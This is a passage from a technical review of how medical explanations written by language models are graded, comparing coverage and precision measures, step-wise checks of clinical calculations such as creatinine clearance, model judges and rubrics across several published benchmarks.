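All 11 measures correlated negatively with completeness, but this doesn't show that explanations closer to the expert's are worse. With only 30 explanations, a correlation needs to be about 0.36 or more in either direction to be statistically significant, and only one of the 33 correlations was. GPT-4's explanations also averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.61 for relevance, so there was little variation to measure. The study gives no evidence that these scores can be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, though it is too small to rule out a modest relationship. It also can't show whether the measures can be used to detect an explanation of a wrong answer,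 because the models already had the right answer.

The automatic scores did somewhat better at comparing models. The raters found GPT-4's explanations more complete than PaLM 2's (3.35 options against 2.67), and most of the scores also put GPT-4 ahead.

### Counting the expert's steps

A model judge can check an explanation for specific points, regardless of wording. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built MedThink-Bench for this purpose. Its 500 questions come from ten public datasets, require several steps of reasoning, and cover ten areas, including diagnosis, treatment and pharmacology. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreements.

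The judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, receives the question, the model's whole explanation and one expert step. It decides whether the explanation supports that step, then does the same for the others. The score for a question is

supported expert steps / all expert steps

The judge compares each expert step with the whole explanation, so a model does not lose credit for ordering or dividing its reasoning differently.

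Zhou and colleagues scored explanations from 12 models this way and had medical experts grade the same explanations. They compared this method with five measures of text similarity and with a judge that was not given the expert steps and had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many the explanation covered.

| Method | Correlation with expert scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of models (Kendall's tau) |
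|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

Kendall's tau compares how two methods order each pair of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that the judge with expert steps agreed with the experts on about 62 of them. The judge without the steps agreed on about 35, close to the 33 expected by chance. BERTScore ranked Med42-70B highest, although the experts rated it lowest.

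Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't seem to be enough for reliable grading. According to the published article, the judge without expert steps received the answer, although the preprint lists only the question and the explanation. This judge was also lenient, giving average scores of 0.82 to 0.91 to models that the experts scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Fluent writing may partly explain this. In *CLExEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's explanations scored 0.881 for communication but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision on one set of difficult cases.

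The high correlations are limited as evidence because the experts also scored explanations by counting steps. They recorded how many steps a question needed and how many of those the explanation contained. According to another part of the article, they checked for the steps already written for the benchmark. If so, the experts and the judge were checking explanations against the same list, which would make agreement more likely. The results show that the judge can count covered steps much as an expert does, but not that this count is a good measure of the whole explanation.

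### A wrong answer with two of three steps

A case in the preprint by Zhou and colleagues shows what the count measures and misses. A 62-year-old man develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus after a week in the hospital for a stroke. A chest X-ray shows signs of pneumonia, and the question is which bacterium most likely caused it. The reference answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

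| Expert step | In the model's explanation? |
|---|---|
| The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection | Yes |
| New symptoms and X-ray changes after a week in the hospital suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia | Yes |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early-onset cases in patients who aren't on a ventilator | No |

Answer-only scoring would give this response a zero. From its score of 2/3, a developer can see that the model recognized the type of pneumonia but got the bacterium wrong. However, the score weights all three steps equally, even though the missing one determines the answer.

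The model also describes the man's white blood cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although the normal range for adults is roughly 4,500 to 11,000. This mistake doesn't affect the score because the judge checks only for the expert steps. The third expert step is doubtful, since doctors commonly use "early-onset" for pneumonia that begins in the first four days of a hospital stay.

### Coverage and precision

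A grader needs to measure both coverage and precision. Coverage, which some papers call recall or completeness, is the share of reference steps that an explanation supports. Precision is the share of the explanation's own claims that are correct.

Take the 87-year-old man whose creatinine clearance is 25.238 mL/min, and suppose that the reference explanation has four steps. It gives the Cockcroft-Gault formula, sets the sex factor to 1 because he is male, uses his actual weight because he is underweight, and reports the result. Four models get the right answer but explain it differently:

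- The concise explanation contains these four steps and nothing else.
- The padded explanation adds that a creatinine of 1.4 rules out kidney disease and that he can take full doses of every drug. Both claims are false.
- The brief explanation names the Cockcroft-Gault formula and gives the result.
- The alternative explanation converts his creatinine to 123.8 µmol/L and uses the version of the formula for that unit, which has a factor of 1.23 for men. It also uses his actual weight, and the calculation is (53 × 48 × 1.23) / 123.8 = 25.3.

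A judge that reads the reference steps literally would reject the alternative formula and its sex factor.

| Explanation | Steps covered | Coverage (%) | Correct claims | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 4 of 4 | 100 | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| Padded | 4 of 4 | 100 | 4 of 6 | 67 |
| Brief | 2 of 4 | 50 | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| Alternative | 2 of 4 | 50 | 4 of 4 | 100 |

Coverage alone ranks the padded explanation equal to the concise one and above the brief and alternative ones, which contain no errors. The usual way to combine precision (P) and coverage (C) into one number, the F1 score 2PC / (P + C), doesn't solve this. It gives the padded explanation 0.80 and the brief and alternative ones 0.67 each, so the only explanation with dangerous advice still comes second. It is better to report precision and coverage separately.

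The grader should check precision against the patient's note and medical knowledge, not against the reference explanation. Otherwise, the alternative explanation would lose marks for precision too. The dataset in *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, each with the clinicians' reasons for the diagnosis. The paper measured only coverage, because a report may omit valid reasons and a reason that appears only in the model's explanation isn't necessarily wrong.

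Because the score leaves out precision, it doesn't penalize wrong reasons, as one of Wu and colleagues' examples shows. A patient with Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. A small Llama model fine-tuned on their dataset correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and covered all three reasons in the report. But it also ruled out organ rejection from missed doses of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, on the grounds that the drug's level in the blood was low. This argument is backwards, since missed doses would cause a low level, but the explanation still scored 3 out of 3.

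*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* measures both properties in MedR-Bench. GPT-4o first removes steps from the model's explanation that restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or add nothing relevant. Efficiency is the share of steps that remain. GPT-4o then searches the web to check whether each remaining step agrees with medical sources. Factuality is the share that do, which makes it a precision score. Removing restated facts matters because they are easy to get right. If the padded explanation also listed six correct facts from the patient's note, its precision would rise from 67 to 83 percent, although its advice would be just as dangerous.

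Many explanations can contain a mistake even when precision is high. DeepSeek-R1's factuality on diagnostic cases was 95 percent. If each step independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, about 40 percent of ten-step explanations would contain at least one false step. To show this, a benchmark can also report the share of explanations with no false claims.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests reports that AI agents write from patient records. A model judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable from the evidence it cites. Only supported claims count toward precision, but the labels distinguish claims that conflict with the record from those that merely lack evidence. For coverage, each scenario has four to eleven required findings. Some of these are absences, which the report must state explicitly. The grade therefore takes account of negation, which barely affects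 a ROUGE-L score.

### Long explanations and brief summaries

A longer explanation has more chances to mention each reference step. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the length of a model's reasoning and its coverage, though they compared only a few models. Longer texts may match more steps by chance, or stronger models may reason more thoroughly. Coverage also correlated with diagnostic accuracy, at 0.71.

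MedR-Bench offers a better test because it includes both DeepSeek-R1's thinking and the summary in its reply for the same cases. The table covers diagnostic cases where the models had all the test results.

| Text graded | Reference steps covered (%) | Efficiency (%) | Factuality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1, reply | 75.11 | 92.80 | 96.84 |
| o3-mini, reply | 75.42 | 94.33 | 94.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reply | 78.27 | 97.17 | 95.03 |
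| Qwen-QwQ, reply | 79.97 | 71.20 | 84.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reply | 83.28 | 95.89 | 98.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 90.79 | 89.73 | 96.31 |

DeepSeek-R1's thinking covered 12.5 percentage points more of the reference steps than its reply did, a bigger difference than the 8.2 points between the best and worst models' replies. DeepSeek-R1 therefore ranks third if evaluators grade its reply and first if they grade its thinking. Factuality was slightly higher in the thinking, so the extra coverage didn't come with a larger share of false steps. Qwen-QwQ's results are more worrying because its long replies had the second-highest coverage but the lowest efficiency and factuality of the five models.

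In MedThink-Bench, OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2 percent of the questions correctly but had lower coverage than MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38.4 percent correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can give a wrong answer after partly valid reasoning, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. But o3's full thinking is also hidden, so Wu and colleagues didn't measure its coverage. In MedThink-Bench, the judge could see only what o3 wrote in its reply, so the model may have considered some of the missing steps without mentioning them.

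But hidden thinking can't explain all the differences. On MedThink-Bench, o3 scored well above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have no separate hidden thinking. In MedR-Bench, o3-mini hides its thinking but covered about as many steps as Baichuan-M1, which doesn't. The main text of Zhou and colleagues' article doesn't report how long the explanations were, so it's unclear whether brevity lowered o3's score. Researchers could test this by asking every model for an explanation of about the same length and then allowing a longer one. If o3's coverage rose much more than the others', brevity would be a likely cause of its lower score.

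Covering more steps can still make an explanation more useful. *MedGuideX* (2026) introduced a model that covered 62.8 percent of the clinicians' steps in MedCaseReasoning, compared with 50.8 percent for GPT-5.0. Two physicians compared the models' explanations on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX's for completeness in 36 comparisons and GPT-5.0's in 3, but were almost evenly split on conciseness (17 to 16). The researchers had selected cases in a way that favored MedGuideX, so the size of its lead isn't reliable.

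Long texts are also harder for the judge to grade. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model raised an idea and later rejected it, but the judge counted the idea as support for an expert step. Such mistakes are more likely when evaluators grade a model's full thinking, which tends to contain more abandoned ideas than a reply does. Evaluators should therefore instruct the judge to count a step only if the model still accepts it at the end.

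### Who wrote the reference explanation

Coverage also depends on who wrote the reference explanation and for what purpose.

| How the reference is written | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts list the steps | MedThink-Bench | The steps are ready for grading | The work is slow, which limits the number of questions |
| Experts write for readers | *JAMA* and Medbullets questions | The text covers the wrong options too | Essential points and background aren't marked |
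| A model extracts steps from case reports | MedCaseReasoning, MedR-Bench | Thousands of cases are available | The report may omit steps, and the model may distort them |
| A program fills in a template | MedCalc-Bench | Every value and intermediate total is explicit | Each calculator has only one route |

In a preprint, Zhou and colleagues criticize MedCaseReasoning for using reasoning generated by a language model as the reference. The criticism is only partly fair, because although OpenAI's o4-mini extracted the reasons, they come from clinicians' published reports and often quote them directly. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged the reasoning steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93 percent.

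The reports are incomplete because their authors wrote them to describe an unusual case, not to record every thought. They rarely explain why doctors ordered particular tests, so MedR-Bench has no coverage score for the task of choosing tests. The authors also knew the final diagnosis when they wrote the report, so a reason that seemed obvious to them may not have been available to someone reading only the first part of the case.

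A reference explanation that a model writes from scratch is cheaper, but it is not based on a clinician's reasoning. Coverage then measures how closely one model agrees with another. If the judge comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the reference, the two may also share misconceptions.

Khandekar and colleagues used templates to produce explanations, and templates suit calculations because the values in them are exact. Text similarity would be an especially poor way to compare a model's explanation with one of these, because a model that copied the template's phrasing but misread the creatinine would score higher than one that did everything correctly in its own words.

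### Rubrics and alternative routes

The simplest way to credit a valid alternative is to store more than one reference explanation. The judge can measure coverage against each one and keep the highest result. Merging them into a single list would be a mistake, because a model would then have to solve the problem by every listed method to get full marks. For the creatinine clearance question, adding a second reference with the µmol/L formula would raise the alternative explanation's coverage from 50 to 100 percent.

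For open-ended diagnosis, writing out every possible line of reasoning soon becomes impractical. Several studies from 2026 instead use rubrics that list what a good response must contain without requiring a particular line of reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, give credit for any clinically defensible equivalent of a required step. They score seven areas from 1 to 5, including factual accuracy, the reasoning process and safety. Efficiency has its own score, which graders shouldn't lower for length alone. Extra detail is acceptable if it clarifies uncertainty or safety, but repetition that hides important points is not.

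Law examiners face the same problem, since two students can reach defensible conclusions by different arguments. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade written legal answers, proposes a separate marking path for each accepted alternative. It also ties every point to a step in the solution and gives no credit for a result stated without reasoning.

Rubrics can also subtract points for unwanted content. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns decisions about hospital patients, has a default rubric that is used when the program can't read the specific one. It gives 10 points for the correct answer and 29 for qualities such as supporting evidence and clear language, and subtracts 6 for unnecessary or imprecise information. A response with the wrong answer could in principle still earn 29 of the 39 available points. *ClinEdge* (2026) also gives most of its weight to qualities other than accuracy,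 with 40 percent for accuracy, 30 percent for clinical reasoning, and 15 percent each for thoroughness and clinical relevance.

Weighted totals let a response make up for a dangerous mistake with good writing and thoroughness. Jiang and colleagues address this with a separate flag for critical safety errors, which clinicians define for each case before seeing any responses. No score in another area can cancel the flag. *SoK* likewise recommends defining the most serious errors in advance. The design is reasonable, but Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different graders would give the same scores with their rubric.

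For the 87-year-old man, a rubric could require a valid form of the Cockcroft-Gault formula, the right factor for that form, his actual weight and a result within the tolerance band. It could also list as a critical error any claim that he can safely take full doses of every drug. With that rubric, the concise and alternative explanations would both get full marks, the brief one would lose points only for what it left out, and the padded one would get a flag.

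## Grading an explanation step by step

Clinical calculations are easier to grade in parts than most medical explanations because nearly all of them involve the same steps. The model has to choose the right formula or points table, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic correctly. Khandekar and colleagues used these steps to classify wrong answers on MedCalc-Bench.

| Class | Meaning | Example from GPT-4 |
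|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model doesn't know the rule or equation | Calls a brain hemorrhage more likely than a leg clot, then adds a point where the Wells criteria subtract two |
| Extraction | The model takes the wrong information from the note | Reports no history of lung clots, although a scan in the note shows several |
| Computation | The model gets the arithmetic wrong | Works out 215 − 10 − (385 / 5) as 142 instead of 128 |
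| Other | Any other cause | |

GPT-4 classified the errors and recorded only the earliest one in each response, because a model that starts with the wrong rule will probably look for the wrong values too. It was 89 percent accurate in the manual check, which is enough to identify the largest class of error, but the shares of the smaller classes are less certain. Miscalculations made up only 13 percent of GPT-4's own wrong answers in the zero-shot chain-of-thought run, so a few misclassified responses could change that figure considerably.

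Because the sorting covered only wrong answers, a wrong formula behind a right answer never entered the count.

### Four separate verdicts

*From Scores to Steps* grades every response, whether or not the answer is right. Each response has separate fields for the formula, the extracted values, the calculation and the final answer. A model judge, DeepSeek-chat, marks each field correct or incorrect.

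| Step | What the judge compares | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The model's formula and the reference formula | It matches any valid version |
| Extracted values | The model's values and the stored values | Every stored value is present and correct |
| Arithmetic | Nothing; it sees only the model's calculation | Every operation is correct |
| Final answer | The model's answer and the reference answer | The two agree |

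The researchers withhold the reference at the arithmetic step so that it can't influence the judge. In the corrected-sodium case, the model added and multiplied correctly but used the wrong formula. A judge given the right result might have failed the arithmetic for not reaching it. Without it at that step, the judge passed the values and the arithmetic and failed the formula and the final answer.

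The verdict on the final answer can catch errors that the other three miss. Suppose a model records the 87-year-old man as male but multiplies by 0.85, the factor for women. The formula could pass, because the judge's prompt accepts any version in the reference, including the one for women. The extracted values and the arithmetic are correct, so they would pass too. Only the final answer of 21.45 would fail, and the four verdicts wouldn't show that the model had used the wrong factor.

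The extraction step has a similar inconsistency. According to the paper's text, an invented value makes a response fail, but under the prompt, the judge must accept variables that aren't in the reference. Anyone who reuses the method should choose one rule and write it into the prompt.

The reference formulas also need checking. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* reports an audit of the formula texts given to its models for the 55 calculators. The audit found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, and ten of those could not reproduce the benchmark's answer. A judge given such a text might mark a correct formula wrong.

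### Overall correctness and first errors

*From Scores to Steps* counts a response as correct overall only if all four verdicts are positive. If F, E, C and A stand for the verdicts on the formula, extraction, calculation and answer, then

overall correctness = P(F and E and C and A)

Two other measures help to locate the errors. The conditional correctness of a step is the chance that a response passes it, given that it passed every earlier step. The first-error rate is the share of failed responses in which that step was the first to go wrong:

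conditional correctness = P(step passes | all earlier steps pass)

first-error rate = P(step is the first to fail | response fails overall)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives the right formula in 80 responses, and 72 of these also have the right values. Of those 72, 63 have correct arithmetic, and 60 of the 63 end with the right answer.

| Step | Responses still correct | Conditional correctness (%) | First errors | First-error rate (%) |
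|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 80 | 80.0 | 20 | 50.0 |
| Extracted values | 72 | 90.0 | 8 | 20.0 |
| Arithmetic | 63 | 87.5 | 9 | 22.5 |
| Final answer | 60 | 95.2 | 3 | 7.5 |

Overall correctness is 60 percent, which is also the product of the four conditional rates. The first-error rates are shares of the 40 failed responses, so they add up to 100 percent.

Half of the failures begin with the formula. If the model were given the right formula every time and the other conditional rates stayed the same, the score would rise to 0.9 × 0.875 × 0.952, or 75 percent. It wouldn't reach 80 percent because some of the 20 repaired responses would fail at a later step. The score could rise less if the model also finds those 20 questions harder in other ways.

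Conditional correctness also helps to explain why GPT-4's miscalculations doubled when Khandekar and colleagues added a worked example to its prompt. The share of responses that reached the arithmetic with the right rule and values rose from 46 to 67 percent. The share of those responses with a miscalculation also rose, from about 17 to 24 percent, possibly because the additional responses involved harder calculations. These figures assume that every right answer had correct steps, which the researchers didn't check.

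Graders can also avoid missing later errors by counting every error. In a separate analysis, *From Scores to Steps* used DeepSeek-reasoner to check each response for eight types of error, counting more than one where they occurred. For Llama 3.1-8B, a worked example cut formula errors from 757 to 295, while arithmetic errors changed little, from 426 to 455. When Khandekar and colleagues counted only the earliest error, a worked example raised miscalculations by the similar Llama 3-8B from 13 to 29 percent of items. The two studies used different judges and versions of the data, but the contrast suggests that counting only the earliest error had missed many arithmetic errors that came after formula errors.

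### GPT-4o's drop from 62.7 to 43.6 percent

With step-wise grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent. If both figures cover the same 940 items, about 180 of its 590 right answers failed the new test. However, besides checking the steps, the new test is also supposed to replace the 5 percent tolerance band with a much narrower one.

*From Scores to Steps* doesn't report how much of the drop comes from each change. The 62.7 percent figure appears only in the abstract, without separate results for rule-based and equation-based calculators. Those results would have helped because points scores already needed an exact match.

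The judge's prompts suggest that the narrower band had little effect, because they allow rounding in both the final answer and the arithmetic. If the judge followed these instructions, most of the drop came from the step checks. But in the paper's discussion of the corrected-sodium case, the answer fails under the strict rule, so it is unclear which standard produced the 43.6 percent figure.

Only 11 of Llama 3.1-8B's chain-of-thought responses had a rounding or precision error, compared with 757 that had a formula error. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o because Llama made so many larger mistakes that it rarely got close enough to the right answer for rounding to matter.

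Researchers could settle the question by grading the same saved responses with each tolerance band, both with and without the step checks. Even then, some failures would have two explanations. The corrected-sodium response uses a wrong formula and its answer falls outside the strict tolerance, so it would fail with either the step checks or the strict tolerance alone.

Errors by the judge may also contribute to the drop. A response has to pass four verdicts, so a judge that wrongly failed 3 percent of correct steps would reject about 11 percent of flawless responses. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how well the judge agrees with experts.

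### What happens without the formula lookup

The conditional measures are more informative when researchers change one part of a system. *From Scores to Steps* reports results for its system, MedRaC, with and without the component that looks up the formula. The model was apparently GPT-4o-mini, since the overall score matches that model's results elsewhere in the paper.

| Measure | With lookup (%) | Without lookup (%) |
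|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 64.68 | 25.64 |
| Conditional correctness of the formula | 92.66 | 46.49 |
| First-error rate of the formula | 20.78 | 71.96 |

The paper's table correctly gives the formula's conditional correctness without the lookup as 46.49 percent. The 7.34 percent in its text is an error. Without the lookup, 74.36 percent of responses failed, and 71.96 percent of those failed first at the formula. So 53.5 percent of all responses had a wrong formula, which leaves 46.5 percent with the right one. The 7.34 percent appears to be the share of responses that had a wrong formula *with* the lookup, since 92.66 percent of those had the right one.

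The lookup seems to help with later steps too. Among responses with the right formula, about 70 percent were correct overall with the lookup and 55 percent without it. The retrieved text may help the model identify which values it needs, but the questions on which the model produced the right formula without the lookup may also differ from the rest.

### A Chinese benchmark with a separate check on units

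*CMedCalc-Bench* (Zhang, Zhu and Wu, 2025) uses a similar scheme for medical calculations in Chinese. It has 1,143 cases and 69 calculators, of which 37 are equation-based and 20 are rule-based. The other 12, called "semantic", turn a description into a grade, such as the New York Heart Association (NYHA) class, which describes how much heart failure limits a patient's activity.

GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the right knowledge, extracted the right values, converted units correctly and reached the right result. Unit conversion is a separate stage because a note may give creatinine in µmol/L when the formula needs mg/dL. Rule-based calculators have no unit conversion stage, and semantic ones have neither unit conversion nor extraction. A failure at one stage counts as a failure at all later stages.

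The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's responses that passed each stage, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Calculator and prompt | Knowledge | Extraction | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation-based, no example | 60.00 | 58.12 | 57.09 | 49.40 |
| Equation-based, with example | 69.05 | 68.38 | 68.21 | 59.66 |
| Rule-based, no example | 47.47 | 45.71 | – | 26.26 |
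| Rule-based, with example | 47.22 | 46.46 | – | 41.16 |
| Semantic, no example | 70.99 | – | – | 52.47 |
| Semantic, with example | 75.93 | – | – | 68.52 |

On equation-based items without an example, GPT-4o lost 40 percentage points at the first stage, which tests knowledge, and 7.7 at the final stage, so about 79 percent of its failures began with missing knowledge and 15 percent with the final calculation. Zhang and colleagues call the final stage the bottleneck because the largest drop between stages occurs there, but that comparison leaves out the responses that failed at the first stage.

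For equation-based calculators, the worked example mainly raised the share of responses with the right knowledge. For rule-based ones, that share barely changed, but among responses that passed extraction, the share with the right result rose from 57 to 89 percent. The example seems to have helped GPT-4o apply the scoring rules more than recall them.

The scheme can't show how often right answers had faulty steps. For all five models that Zhang and colleagues graded by stage, the final-stage percentages are identical to the answer-only scores. If the stages were cumulative, this would mean that no right answer followed a failed stage. The final-stage column is probably just the answer-only score.

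Some of the published error cases are also hard to assign to a stage. GPT-4o converted a creatinine of 969 µmol/L to mg/dL by multiplying it by 0.0113, but wrote 10.90 instead of 10.95. The paper lists this as a unit error, although the conversion factor was right and the mistake was in the multiplication. In another case, the note recorded that the patient had no heart murmurs, but GPT-4o claimed that the note had no information about them. The paper lists this as a knowledge error, although the model had misread the note.

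If the reference is wrong, a single step can be misgraded, just as an answer can. For example, one patient had a history of high blood pressure, but it was well controlled at 118/61 mmHg. On HAS-BLED, a score for the risk of serious bleeding, GPT-4o gave no point for this history, while the reference gave one. GPT-4o was right, because the published score gives that point only for uncontrolled high blood pressure, with a systolic value above 160 mmHg.

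Zhang and colleagues also wrote 400 cases in which the answer can't be calculated because the note lacks a value or contradicts itself. DeepSeek-V3 refused 64 percent of them when the prompt included an example with an answer and 88 percent when the example showed a refusal. In step-wise grading, a model that correctly identifies the missing value and stops should pass the extraction step, and the grader should mark the arithmetic "not applicable" rather than wrong.

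### Checking the arithmetic with code

A model judge is a poor choice for checking arithmetic that a program can check exactly. When *From Scores to Steps* tested MedRaC without its Python component, three judges scored the conditional correctness of MedRaC's arithmetic at 76.5, 87.0 and 96.4 percent. The judges may have passed different responses at the earlier steps, but a range of 20 percentage points is too wide for a question with a definite answer.

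Ye and colleagues describe a medical score as a set of facts from the note and a fixed rule that turns them into a number. A grader can therefore run the benchmark's own script on the values the model extracted, as well as recompute the calculation exactly as the model wrote it. For the 87-year-old man, whose correct result is 25.24, these two checks distinguish three kinds of error.

| Model's error | Model's answer | Script run on the model's values | Model's calculation, recomputed |
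|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the creatinine as 1.7 | 20.78 | 20.78 | 20.78 |
| Uses the factor for women | 21.45 | 25.24 | 21.45 |
| Divides 2,544 by 100.8 incorrectly | 22.54 | 25.24 | 25.24 |

In the first row, all three numbers agree, so the model's only error was in reading the note. In the second row, the written arithmetic is correct but the result doesn't match the script's, which suggests that the formula is wrong. In the third row, recomputing the model's calculation gives the right answer, so the error is in the arithmetic. The first error is the only one that requires a comparison with the stored values.

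*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* applied a simpler version of this test to its system's 146 wrong answers. In 80 cases, at least one extracted value didn't match the stored one. In the other 66, all the values matched, so the researchers attributed the error to the calculator program that GPT-5.5 had written. But at least 10 of those 66 errors must have had another cause, because only about 56 items came out wrong when the researchers ran the same programs on the stored values. A value may have counted as a match but reached the program in a different format.

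One of the 80 extraction errors involved a 47-year-old man taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so his HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event, came out as 4 instead of 5. The program can show that the cholesterol value is wrong, but not whether the model missed the drug or lacked the knowledge that it lowers cholesterol.

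To check the arithmetic automatically, the grader also needs to find it in the response. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to write its reasoning in a form resembling Python code. Each step has a name, inputs and outputs that a program can read. They tested the model on a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench and included the formula or rules in the prompt.

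| Check | Responses that failed (%) | Accuracy if failed (%) | Accuracy if passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula items: the written math is correct | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |
| Rule items: the model evaluates each rule once | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
| Rule items: the points add up to the total | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |

On formula items, almost half the responses failed the math check, but their final answers were right just as often as those of the other responses. Most of the errors were presumably too small to put the answer outside the 5 percent band. On rule items, responses that skipped a rule or got the sum wrong were right much less often, since one missing point is enough to make the answer wrong.

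An arithmetic check therefore needs its own tolerance, or it will treat harmless rounding as a failure. One option is to round the correct result to as many decimal places as the model wrote, then compare the two. For 969 × 0.0113, 10.95 would pass and 10.90 would fail. The rule would also catch another of GPT-4o's errors in *CMedCalc-Bench*, where it calculated 103.5 − 0.42 × 38 as 89.34 instead of 87.54. A 5 percent tolerance would miss that error, which is only about 2 percent of the result.

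The grading script can be wrong too. Among other faults in MedCalc-Bench, Krohn-Grimberghe corrected a kidney function formula that used a constant of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. A grader that ran the old script would have failed correct results for men. Code written by a language model needs at least as much testing. GPT-5.5's steroid converter looked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

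The researchers tested each of GPT-5.5's programs on eight random training examples, which evidently wasn't enough to expose this fault. Even the reference answer of 6.03 mg looks slightly low, because standard tables equate 20 mg of hydrocortisone with 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which gives 6.11 mg for this patient. The difference is within a 5 percent tolerance but would matter under a strict one.

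A second script can help find such faults. For *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat had every solver reimplemented from the specification and the printed prompts, without reference to the original solving code. This also exposed five prompts that allowed more than one defensible method, and he rewrote them. But an AI coding assistant helped write both versions and their shared specification, so both could contain the same misunderstanding. For clinical calculators, it would be safer to have someone write the second script directly from the published rule.

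### Points scores with many criteria

Four verdicts per response can be too few when a calculator adds up points for many facts. Some MedCalc-Bench calculators need 31 facts, and a single wrong one fails the whole extraction step. If a model gets each fact right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all 31 right only 53 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a calculator that needs three facts. The pass rate can therefore be lower for calculators with more facts even if the model extracts each fact just as accurately.

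A grader can report the share of correct facts alongside the pass rate, but neither replaces the other. The tool-augmented system extracted 97.47 percent of the required values correctly, but only 86.73 percent of its final answers were right. A separate verdict for each criterion is more useful to a developer because it shows which criteria the model tends to miss.

Extraction and knowledge are also harder to separate for these scores. For example, deciding whether a note describes "mild" or "severe" fluid in the abdomen may take clinical judgment. *From Scores to Steps* lists "clinical misinterpretation" separately from extracting the wrong value among its eight error types, but has no such category among its four main verdicts.

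### Diagnosis without a fixed formula

Step-wise grading fits diagnosis less well because diagnosis has no standard formula or list of inputs. One doctor may begin with the most likely disease and another with the most dangerous, and both may reason soundly. A grader can check whether the model's explanation covers an expert's steps, or label each step in the explanation as right or wrong.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can do this labeling. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a version with errors. Language models inserted the errors, a program checked which steps had changed, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The 14 types of error include invented findings, missing safety checks, overlooked diagnoses and conclusions that ignore the patient's circumstances.

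In one example, the altered reasoning includes a made-up blood test result at step 5 and relies on it at steps 8 and 9, but still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumor called an immature teratoma. Answer-only scoring would give this explanation full marks, and so might a grader that only counted how many of the expert's steps appeared in it.

The main score in *MedPRMBench* gives equal weight to recognizing wrong steps and recognizing right ones. For each group, it uses the F1 score:

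score = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for right steps

The combined score can make a poor grader look better than it is. A model that accepted every step would find no errors but could still score close to 50 percent if most steps were right. Meditron3-8B found only 9.7 percent of the wrong steps and scored 46.8 percent. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of errors found and the share of correct explanations wrongly flagged.

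Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 models to act as graders, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4 percent. A Qwen3-8B model that they trained for the task scored 86.6 percent. Its training examples came from the same process as the test, so it had an advantage over the other models and may do less well on errors that arise naturally.

Even this trained model missed nearly half of the errors in which the reasoning skipped a necessary step, and about a third of those involving safety. Omissions are hard to label because there is no false sentence to mark. If a model recommends a drug without checking for allergies, the grader has to notice that the check is missing and then decide which step to mark. For critical checks like this, using a list of requirements for each case is probably more reliable than looking for false sentences.

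Physicians don't always agree on the labels. On a sample of 1,000 cases, two independent sets of labels differed on about 15 percent of the steps. Looking up the formula or redoing the arithmetic can often settle a disagreement about a calculation, but in diagnosis two experts may both have good reasons for different labels.

Requiring every step to be right also makes less sense for a diagnostic explanation than for a calculation. A wrong value in a calculation usually affects everything that follows, whereas a diagnostic explanation may include a false side remark that doesn't affect the conclusion. Grading the severity of each error could help, but the grades need to distinguish between cases. Zheng and colleagues used four levels, but 97 percent of their altered explanations fell into the top two.

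## Testing the grader against clinicians and reporting both grades

A model judge's grades are useful only if clinicians would mostly give the same ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. When studies compared the judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied a lot between tasks. Anyone who builds a benchmark therefore has to test the judge on that benchmark's explanations.

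### Drawing a sample and grading it blind

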